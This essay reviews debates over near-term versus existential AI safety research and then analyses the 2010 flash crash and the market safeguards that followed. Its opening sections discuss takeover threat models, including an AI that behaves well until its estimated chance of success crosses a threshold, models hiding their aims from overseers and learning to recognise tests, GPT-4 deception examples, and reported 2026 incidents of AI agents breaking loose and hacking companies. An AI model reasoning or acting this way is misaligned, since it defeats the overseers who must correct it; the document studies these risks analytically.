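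Nobody disputes that humanity cannot retry after extinction, but whether an AI could take over, whether it would hide its intentions and whether safety training would carry over to that situation are empirical questions. Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accepts that AI will probably become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it behaved maliciously, but he argues that people would see growing failures first. He imagines a long series of models used in the real world, each a little more capable than the last. A tendency to act covertly would change gradually across the series, and a model that was still bad at other tasks would be unlikely to hide its intentions perfectly. He does not promise a good outcome, because developers might have many chances to learn and miss them all.

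Another commenter shows how gradual progress could still produce a sudden takeover attempt. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for the first 22 days, so the developers have no bad behaviour to learn from. If they trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it tries on day 18. They may then catch it and study what it did, but they run an 18% risk that it succeeds.

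Barak objects that this treats AI as a single entity interested only in takeover. With many copies from several companies, some would probably reveal their aims by acting too early. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one early attempt would be 63%. But copies of the same model share the same weights, so they may well make the same judgement. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers, disagrees with him about what failure would look like. This co-author expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, which would look like progress, as models get better at recognising tests and companies train against whatever they detect.

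The incidents of 2026 support Barak on one point, because serious failures did come before any fatal one. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. Christiano thinks the attack on the AI company Hugging Face unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not aim to take over fully and did not see humans as obstacles.

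It's less clear that these failures are teaching developers enough. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI gave only a partial explanation at the end of July, and the public learned in August that things were much worse. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The 2026 incidents bear mostly on the third.

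### Research without feedback

If researchers can't trust their tests on current systems, they need some other way to find their mistakes. Researchers who study only imagined machines may work for years from a false assumption, with no experiment to expose it. Mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, but they can't check whether its assumptions describe a machine that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious objection to long-horizon research, and much the same concern leads Amodei to prefer problems that researchers can test.

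In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nature is sometimes unfair. Space probe designers cannot test a probe in the exact conditions of its mission either, but they sometimes succeed on the first try by using robust tools and theories that predict well. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack such tools and theories.

The space probe example also supports their critics. Engineers trust the theories behind a probe because people have tested them in many other situations, and engineers can test many of the probe's parts on the ground. If AI needs equally reliable theories, someone has to develop them by studying existing AI systems. Unlike work on fixing cars, this research would aim to find laws that hold as systems become more capable.

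*AGI Ruin* allows that researchers could predict which problems will appear later, deliberately create them in weaker systems and try to solve them there. Yudkowsky doubts that they can predict all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that carry over. These are reasons to expect such research to miss things, but they don't make it worthless.

Failures in current systems can also be a reason for pessimism about future ones. One commenter in the discussion of Barak's post would be more hopeful if models almost never lied in their written reasoning or deleted whole codebases, or if researchers could fully explain GPT-2 Small, an early and fairly simple language model. Because present methods fail in these easier cases, the commenter doubts that they will work in harder ones. This is reasonable even for someone who thinks a passed test means little, since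 a method that can't control a system that isn't resisting is unlikely to control one that resists.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests aligning stronger AI systems in small steps instead of one large leap. AI systems about as capable as the best human researchers could align a slightly stronger system, which could align the next, so each step would resemble the problem people face now. The essay gives the example of 10,000 copies of highly competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed, which would provide 100,000 researcher-years of work every year.

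The plan depends on the first systems being trustworthy, which people would have to establish themselves. Errors can also accumulate. If each step had a 95% chance of success and no failure could be repaired, all ten steps in a sequence would succeed only about 60% of the time. The odds would be much better if most failures remained detectable and developers could repair them along the way.

### When the technology changes

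Safety methods can become obsolete even if no AI deceives anyone, because a change in technology can remove the problem they address, or leave the problem but make the solution useless. In the 1890s, New York had over a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure threatened public health. Cars removed the manure but brought exhaust fumes. Collisions were a danger in both periods, but methods for restraining runaway horses would not have helped anyone invent the airbag.

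Some safety methods rest on assumptions that might fail before the most dangerous AI systems arrive. Engineers can usually test a model between training and release, but if future systems kept learning after their release, a test could be out of date within weeks. Other methods assume that developers train models by making many small adjustments to their weights, or that they give a system separate tasks with scores.

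The argument has two premises, that the technology will change in some basic way before the first dangerous systems appear and that today's solutions depend on its present form. Both affect t, the expected share of a result's value that survives. Let p be the probability that those systems use today's basic methods, a the share that survives if they do, and b the share that survives if they don't. Then t = pa + (1 − p)b. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, for instance, t is 0.34 when p is 0.6 and 0.46 when p is 0.9.

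The argument weakens if dangerous AI is close, because the technology has less time to change. *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, says that MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Anyone who expects it that soon should give less weight to a possible change in technology than someone who expects to wait fifty years.

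Barak adds that if superintelligence requires a completely different approach, it will probably take longer, and current systems are less dangerous than people fear. A commenter replies that several routes could be open at once and that a breakthrough could come at any time. Barak calls this "anti-empirical", because no evidence from current systems could count against an unknown breakthrough that builds on present capabilities but makes present safety methods useless. The commenter denies ignoring evidence and says that current methods already show signs of failing. Barak agrees that the field needs new alignment methods.

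Long-horizon research faces the same risk of obsolescence, and perhaps a greater one. Someone who designs safeguards for a machine fifty years away has to guess how it will work, which isn't necessary with current systems. The risk is lower for research that depends less on a system's design. For example, Critch and Krueger define prepotence by what a system does to the world, so the concept could outlast neural networks, even if it doesn't tell an engineer how to build anything.

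### From different research to a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their minds about the danger. *The Problem* says human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods. In September 2026, Soares repeated in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if people build smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, the most likely result is that everyone dies.

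Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their emphasis on what to do about existential risk from AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because restraint by all the leading developers would only gain time unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. Soares now wants governments to attempt something on that scale. In an interview with Exame, *"Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes"* (2026), he proposes that the United States and China treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. Exame reports that he worked on the technical problem of alignment for about a decade, and it describes his book with Yudkowsky as his abandonment of that approach.

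In the same interview, Soares says that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He compares companies' safety teams to alchemists who install fume hoods, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work. The original argument was that existential risk needs different research. Soares now thinks that no research is likely to be ready in time unless governments first stop the AI race. This view also counts against relying on long-horizon research.

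Christiano gives research a larger role. In his 2026 lectures he says the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, and puts the risk at roughly 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He thinks the world should probably slow down now while it develops better security and governance. He bases much of this on how current models behave, but he also leads the Alignment Research Center, which Wiblin describes as working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

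## The case for present harms in their own right, and against the near/long division

Supporters of near-term work and researchers who put existential risk first mostly argue about how far research on today's systems helps prevent a future catastrophe. Other researchers think this is the wrong question. Some hold that harms from deployed systems deserve research because people are suffering them, whether or not the research also helps prevent a future catastrophe. Others hold that "near-term" and "long-term" each combine several separate questions, so choosing between them makes little sense.

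### People whom AI already harms

Kate Crawford argued for attention to present harms in a 2016 opinion article for the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She complained that warnings about machines smarter than people had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, while machine learning might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the legal system. She was concerned about programs that categorise people and choose which adverts they see, and that can have sexism and racism built in. At the end of the article, quoted by Boing Boing, Crawford observes that the loudest voices on superintelligence are those of affluent white men. For them, she suggests, the biggest threat may be an "artificially intelligent apex predator", but for people who already face bias "the threats are here". Crawford and Calo (2016) made a similar complaint in *Nature*,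 in *There is a blind spot in AI research*.

Crawford makes a moral claim, that present harms deserve attention in themselves, and an empirical one, that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from them. The preliminary studies that Häggström (2024) reviews in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* do not support the empirical claim, but the moral claim can be true without it. Crawford's remark about affluent white men may explain why some people overlook discrimination, but it is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

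A more recent version of the argument relies on efficiency. *The Usefulness Ceiling* (2025), a blog post disputing that AI will soon replace humans, concedes that research resources are not zero-sum, but calls it inefficient to put significant effort into risks that are highly unlikely to materialise soon when large near-term risks already exist. This is a weaker basis than Crawford's moral claim because it depends on a forecast. Someone who thinks the distant risk is likely, or close, no longer has this reason to put present harms first. The forecast became harder to defend after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although that attack fell far short of AI replacing humans.

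### The same research for a different reason

Two researchers with different motives could write a paper together on Crawford's example of a racially biased program that scores criminal defendants. One might want to stop courts from treating defendants unfairly. The other might see a convenient example of a system that learned the wrong thing from its data, and hope to develop a method that will also work on much more capable systems.

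They would disagree about which project to choose next. Let P again be the value of preventing harm today, L the value of long-horizon research, and t the share of L gained through transfer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1,000. Project A has a P of 100 and a t of 0, while project B has a P of 10 and a t of 0.3. A researcher who adds P and tL prefers B, by 310 to 100, while one who counts only the present harm prefers A, by 100 to 10. To her, choosing B would leave people to suffer a large harm because studying it doesn't inform long-horizon research.

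The two researchers may also disagree about when they have finished. The court could solve the defendants' problem by stopping its use of the program. The first researcher would consider that a complete success, but the second would be disappointed to have learned nothing that applies to other systems. If someone proved that no method for correcting the program could transfer to more capable AI, the second researcher would have a reason to leave, but the defendants would still need help. This is why people who care about present harms can welcome the research and still object when its supporters describe it as practice.

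The objection needs some moral basis for putting P ahead of a much larger L. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, mention two possibilities: that people have a special obligation to those alive today, and that they should help the worst off first. Crawford's emphasis on people who already face marginalisation fits the second well. But Baum finds it ironic that many people oppose racial bias because they think all lives count equally, while the same principle leads some longtermists to neglect racial bias because far more people could live in the future than are alive now.

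If a catastrophe could happen soon, it would also threaten the people whom Crawford wants to protect, so neither moral view settles the matter. The disagreement then becomes factual. Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on existential risk, calls the reality of that risk a core issue in the conflict. He cites the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who dismissed it as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He accepts that there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere if she is right. But he thinks she is wrong, and complains that critics like her rarely explain where the arguments for existential risk fail.

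People who work on present harms don't always need to show that long-term risks are small. A doctor who treats malaria doesn't have to show that asteroids are harmless, but she does have to show that, or something close to it, if she tells astronomers to stop looking for them. The case for working on present harms is therefore stronger than the case for silencing people who work on something else. Häggström expected to find both camps telling each other to give way, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

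### Four questions inside "near-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They find that writers use them for clusters of issues that differ in four ways, and that even a single author may define one label by date and the other by how advanced the technology is. They list self-driving car accidents among the issues people usually call near-term. These accidents differ from the 2010 flash crash on their four dimensions, although most writers would put both under the same label.

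| Dimension | Question | 2010 flash crash | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced is the system? | Hardly at all: the programs followed fixed rules | More so: developers train it on driving data, but for one task |
| Impacts | How far into the future do the effects reach? | Prices recovered within about half an hour, though new market rules can last for years | Injuries can last a lifetime, and choices about who bears the risk could shape roads for decades |
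| Certainty | How well do people understand the problem? | Nobody doubts that it happened, but its causes are open to dispute | People can investigate ordinary crashes, but know much less about long-tail events |
| Extremity | How large is the harm? | Very large on paper for a few minutes, and no reported deaths | Usually a few people per crash, but possibly many across a whole fleet |

Each dimension is a spectrum, so no natural point divides near from long. People might use the labels to mean capabilities or impacts. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why researchers choose their topics. For example, Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is about certainty, and funders care about extremity when they look for whatever could affect the most people most deeply. These motives often conflict, since the largest possible harms tend to be the least certain.

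Confusing the dimensions can lead people to rebut arguments their opponents didn't make. Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence by citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagree about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it now.

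The labels may also hide the lasting effects of current technology, which have no obvious place if "near-term" means both current technology and immediate effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether unfair algorithms in use today could make some inequalities irreversible, and how programs that need a lot of personal data are changing what people expect to keep private. Much of their own work is on these lasting effects because they think others have neglected them. Bailey and Schneider, in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, similarly refuse to choose between machines of the distant future and present worries such as data privacy, and argue that people should concentrate on the harm AI could do to their freedom to think.

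Researchers can use the four dimensions to state a disagreement, but not to resolve it. Two people could place self-driving cars identically on every row of the table and still disagree about whether to fund research on them. Placing an issue can also require answering the question in dispute. Anyone who rates advanced AI as extreme has already assumed that it could do enormous harm, as Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge.

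Häggström objects more simply that the words have become misleading. In 2020, a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates were below ten years. Häggström proposes dropping "long-term" because it is a confusing name for something many leading experts think may happen this decade. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, keep the words but define them by capability. Near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment, while long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence and so could, by this definition, arrive next year.

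### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

If the two groups share problems, they may be able to help each other. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the divide a mistake. They argue that policies, research directions and collaborations set up now could affect long-term outcomes, so researchers concerned with the long term should pay attention to current issues. Researchers on current issues could in turn use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency planning. This is a good reason for each group to read the other's work, but it does not determine how much a funder should spend on either.

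The groups could also support the same policy for different reasons, without either giving way. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement. When people urgently need to settle something practical, they set aside a dispute over principles that they are unlikely to resolve soon. Countries with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. In AI policy, one person may want rules against machine-made disinformation because it corrupts elections now, and another because a badly informed society would handle a future AI crisis worse.

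Such agreements have weaknesses. They can fail when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out which cases they cover. The two sides may also stop debating too early and miss a better policy that both would have preferred. Or they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. A rule that requires car makers to report every serious crash is specific enough to avoid this last problem.

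The approach suits laws better than research budgets. Two legislators can vote for the same rule for opposite reasons and each get everything they wanted. A researcher with only one year must choose a project, and the reasons matter whenever the two groups would choose different projects.

### How present AI could raise existential risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect the two sides more directly. They argue that AI could raise existential risk without ever becoming very capable, by acting as what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a risk factor. A risk factor need not be a catastrophe in itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the standard example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear weapons or the invention of something worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several routes from current AI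 to such outcomes:

- Rivalry between states: an AI arms race diverts money and attention from other dangers, tempts developers to skimp on safety and makes a war more likely.
- Information: programs that recommend whatever keeps people online spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions, so societies respond worse to a pandemic or to climate change.
- Surveillance: facial recognition and similar tools make it easier to maintain a repressive regime. If such a regime became permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.
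- Misuse: someone uses AI to help design a dangerous pathogen.

The two standard examples, trading programs and self-driving cars, are not on any of these routes. If the argument succeeds, it favours near-term research on arms races, surveillance and recommendation systems, and gives little support to research on trading programs or self-driving cars.

For each route, researchers would at least have to show how much AI changes the risk factor, compared with what would have happened without AI, and how much the risk factor changes the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI rivalry raises the probability of a great-power war this century from 20% to 25%, and that such a war raises the probability of an existential catastrophe from 1% to 5%. AI would then add 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 percentage points, to existential risk, and work that halved AI's effect on the chance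 of war would remove 0.1 points. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, so alignment research that cut that risk by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%, would achieve as much, though other numbers could easily reverse the comparison.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate such numbers, but their diagram is a useful list of things to measure. They note that rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of risk in the diagram, whereas surveillance affects only one, but they call any conclusion from this speculative. One strong link can matter more than five weak ones. They also mostly set aside ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as by helping people respond to other dangers, so they don't claim to know the net effect.

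Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops the related idea that a catastrophe could be accumulative as well as decisive. Most writers imagine a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent system brings about suddenly. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken institutions until some triggering event caused a collapse from which people could not recover. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

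She illustrates it with a scenario, set in 2040, of a catastrophe that no single AI system could have caused. Fabricated media have destroyed trust, surveillance has spread, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy to attack. Interactions among AI trading systems go beyond flash crashes and keep markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

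An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This supports her claim that a collapse could spread. It doesn't show that people couldn't recover, which is what would make the collapse existential, and societies survived COVID-19.

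Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that accumulated effects are too complicated to predict. She sees the complexity as an advantage because it draws attention to interactions that simpler models miss. That may make her model more realistic, but it doesn't make it testable. To test it, researchers would need to specify in advance which measurements show that a society is becoming more fragile and at what level collapse becomes likely, then check their simulations against past crises. Kasirzadeh calls for much of this work. She says there is no inherent reason to find accumulative catastrophe less plausible than the decisive kind, but until someone does the work, its probability remains almost entirely open.

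Flash crashes could provide a small part of the evidence. In Kasirzadeh's account, societies partly recover from individual shocks while their overall resilience declines. Prices recovering within half an hour is consistent with this, but a market that became sturdier after each crash would be evidence against it. If regulators learn from crashes faster than new technology creates weaknesses, damage isn't accumulating in that part of the economy.

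Crawford's supporters might be uneasy with both arguments. A person who loses a job because of a biased program has a complaint whether or not the bias contributes to the fall of civilisation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that concern for present harms is overdue and merited, but their argument, like Kasirzadeh's, gives most weight to the harms with the worst possible consequences. A serious injustice could therefore rank low because it does not lead to something worse.

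### What a blurred boundary leaves open

Researchers who put existential risk first can accept most of this and keep their conclusion. Even if capabilities lie on a spectrum with no exact boundary, the systems at one end can still need research that the systems at the other end do not. For example, a system able to overpower its makers might hide its goals from an examiner, which a trading program that follows a fixed rule cannot do.

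Häggström takes roughly this view. He grants that there are grey areas, especially in the study of large language models, but finds it useful to distinguish research on existential risk from research on present-day harms. Baum cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's stronger claim that creating and studying systems with broad, human-level scope is "qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. Goertzel offers this as a hypothesis about general intelligence research, so it only indirectly supports the case for a separate kind of safety work.

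The critics of the near/long division need not disagree. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that researchers have real differences in priority and want them to describe those differences more precisely. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do. Such a network might notice that public trust was collapsing, but it would be poorly suited to detecting whether a particular model was concealing its aims. Kasirzadeh does think some work on one kind of risk can help with the other, and points out that interpretability research began with social risks and now also serves the study of existential ones.

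The reply is less convincing for systems in the middle of the spectrum. Häggström notes that GPT-4, a language model already in public use, showed signs of deceptive skill in examples involving a CAPTCHA test and insider trading. These were isolated and fairly harmless, but he worries that a larger model might learn to deceive more systematically in pursuit of a hidden goal. Someone who studies deception in a model like GPT-4 may prevent fraud this year and also learn something about the more dangerous case, so she has much less reason to choose between the two camps than someone who studies the trading rules of 2010.

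## The 2010 flash crash and the safeguards that followed

The 2010 flash crash is one of the few accidents in the near-term safety literature for which investigators have account-by-account records. US regulators began changing the market's rules within weeks, and the new rules have since faced several real tests. It is therefore possible to check how well AI safety researchers describe the crash, how much harm the later safeguards prevented, and who deserves credit for them.

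### How the crash unfolded

The joint report by CFTC and SEC staff, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted in summary, is the fullest official account. The report begins with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Investors use E-minis to bet on the US share market or to protect themselves against a fall. Each contract was worth about $55,000 on the day of the crash.

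By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, worries about Greek debt had already weakened the market. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. These offers form the buy side of the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. When there are few of them, even a moderate sale can use up the highest offers and push the price down to the next ones.

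At 2:32 a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect shares it already owned. Its execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

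High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, were buying cheap E-minis and selling either the index's shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds those shares, which spread the fall from futures to stocks. Both the E-mini and SPY lost about 3% in four minutes.

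In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators' staff called a "hot-potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

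At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is triggered when waiting orders would otherwise push the price more than six index points at once (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017, *The Flash Crash*). Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to find a starting price. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, although the selling program kept running until about 2:51.

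A second crisis occurred in individual shares while the E-mini was recovering. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused automatically after a large price move so that staff could assess it. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely.

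For some shares, the only offers left were stub quotes. These were placeholder prices, far from the real ones, that firms posted because the rules required them to keep quoting. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash* (2016), give the example of Accenture, a consulting company whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Other trades took place at $100,000 a share.

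Such trades were a small part of the afternoon's business, since over 98% of shares changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed, but they did not cancel trades with smaller price changes, such as sales of shares at half their value.

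### The feedback in the selling rule

The selling program used trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders exchange 30,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 9% of that, or 2,700, in the next. If traders then pass contracts among themselves and triple the volume to 90,000, the program sells 8,100, even though no new buyer has arrived.

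The strength of the feedback depends on how often each contract changes hands. Suppose other trading is a steady 30,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. The program's sales per minute, *s*, then settle where s = 0.09 × (30,000 + ks), which gives s = 2,700 / (1 − 0.09k). If nobody resells the contracts, k is 1 and the program sells about 2,970 a minute. If k is 5 it sells about 4,900, and if k is 10 it sells 27,000. Above a k of about 11, sales never settle, because each minute's sales generate enough trading to make the next minute's sales larger.

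A programmer who tested this rule in a calm market would see nothing wrong, because the danger depends on how other traders respond. The company could have limited the damage by setting a minimum price or spreading the sale over more time, as it had done before.

In Russell and colleagues' terms, the program met its requirement but its assumption failed, because high volume did not mean many willing buyers that afternoon. The regulators' staff similarly concluded that high volume is not a reliable indicator of liquidity when prices are very volatile.

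### Did the trading programs overreact?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that trading systems "unexpectedly overreacted to market aberrations" and created a feedback loop. The best evidence comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the buying and selling accounts. The records cover more than 15,000 accounts.

Kirilenko and colleagues first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without holding much. They used only the three days before the crash, so that a firm's behaviour on 6 May could not affect its classification. An account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days, finish each day, on average, with a position no larger than 5% of its trading volume, and keep its holdings close to that position during the day. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency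 Traders and the others Market Makers.

During the four days, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of the number the mutual fund company was selling. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000. They had no obligation to buy more, and holding more would have exposed them to larger losses.

Kirilenko and colleagues then compared the change in traders' holdings each second with the change in price in that second and the previous 20. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling. This pattern did not change significantly as prices collapsed on 6 May, but the slower market makers' pattern did. High-frequency traders accounted for about 29% of trading that day, down from 34% over the previous three days.

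So the high-frequency traders' programs seem to have done roughly what they always did, but that doesn't make them harmless. They regularly trade just ahead of price changes. Just before the lowest asking price rose, for instance, they made about 58% of the purchases that used up existing offers, compared with their usual 34%. This may matter little when there are many buyers and sellers, but a great deal when buyers are scarce. High-frequency traders' sale of 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt coincided with another large fall in price, while the market makers kept what they had bought until after it.

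The evidence has limits. A statistical test over 13 minutes could miss a real change in behaviour, and the records include only completed trades, not cancelled orders. They also cover only futures, and in the stock market many programs did change their behaviour by stopping trading. The two main accounts of the crash are not independent, because CFTC and SEC staff based part of their description of the futures market on an early version of this paper.

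Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the feedback loop, but "overreacted" is misleading for the futures market, where the selling program followed its rule and the high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern. "Unexpectedly" is only partly right. Nobody predicted the date, but the economists Huang and Wang had published a model in 2008 in which a sudden excess of sell orders causes a crash without any bad news. In their model, staying in the market costs money, so market makers choose to take on too little risk to absorb a large sale.

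The difference affects what researchers should try to fix. If individual programs overreact, each owner can make its own program more robust to strange inputs. In their section on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend detectors that spot anomalies, trigger a fail-safe and call in a person. Many share-trading firms had similar safeguards on 6 May, and they worked as intended, but when many firms protected themselves at once, there was nobody left to buy.

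### Rival explanations

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, disputed the blame placed on the mutual fund company. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading. In the three and a half minutes before the lowest price, the company accounted for less than 5% of sales, and it sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising.

These figures are compatible with the regulators' account. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume tripled, its sales would be only 3% of the new volume. A share of total sales also understates the company's importance, because so much of the trading consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions rather than trading in and out sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those building up positions bought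 about 50,000. The company's program sold about 35,000. Without those sales, and if everyone else had behaved the same way, these investors would have bought slightly more contracts than they sold.

CME Group also had an interest in how the crash was explained, since both it and its customer were under suspicion. But CME is right that the sale was lawful and began after the market had started falling.

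Another explanation is that the markets became disconnected. Normally, when a large seller pushes the price down on one exchange, arbitrageurs buy there and sell elsewhere, which in effect connects the seller with buyers in other markets. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same securities began to differ unusually across exchanges seconds before the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) argues that arbitrage broke down and left the seller relying on the few buyers in its own market.

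They call their evidence suggestive, and the breakdown could have been a result of the turmoil as well as a cause, since arbitrageurs have good reason to stop trading when prices move too fast to trust. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the disconnection cost the mutual fund company an extra $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or between 2.4% and 5.6% of the value of the sale. He hopes that a measure of price differences could warn investors three to ten minutes before a crash. The warning Menkveld describes came only seconds ahead, which might be enough for an exchange's computer but not for most people. To be useful, a warning would also have to avoid false alarms on ordinary days.

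The third explanation is spoofing, the crime of placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, used a program to do this. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program kept several very large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer. On 6 May it changed them more than 81,000 times so that they would almost never be filled. The orders were worth about $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began.

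Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and accepted the civil court's finding that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. In January 2020 a judge spared him jail, partly because he had helped prosecutors understand similar schemes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). His admission establishes that he broke the law, but it is weak evidence of how much his orders affected the price.

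Aldrich and colleagues examined that question with order-book data accurate to the millisecond. They found little or no relationship between imbalances that far from the current price and later price movements. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and concluded that the large sale in an already weak market was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some trading programs were looking for signals deep in the order book, because nobody outside the firms knows what those programs did.

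If Sarao's orders contributed, the crash was partly deliberate abuse, and only the rest fits the definition of a near-term safety problem. The best-supported cause is the large sale into a market with few buyers, and failed arbitrage may have made the fall worse. No explanation is certain, because investigators cannot test what would have happened without a particular trader.

### What the regulators changed

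Within two weeks, the SEC was working with exchanges on a way to pause trading in individual shares. It approved the first version on 10 June 2010. If the price of an S&P 500 share moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the US for five minutes. At a joint advisory meeting in November, officials said they had extended the pauses to more shares and funds, had clarified which trades exchanges would cancel, and were about to approve rules on stub quotes (CFTC, 2010).

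Other changes followed over the next three years.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it could have done on 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands on single shares ("limit up-limit down") | Block trades too far from the average price of the past five minutes, and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays stuck at the edge | Prevented one-cent and $100,000 trades |
| Market-wide halts | Stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and close the market after a 20% fall | Stopped share trading near the bottom; the old rules required at least a 10% fall and never came into effect |
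| Pre-trade risk checks | Make brokers block orders that exceed a set limit or look like mistakes | Probably little, since the large sale was deliberate and the program sent it in small pieces |

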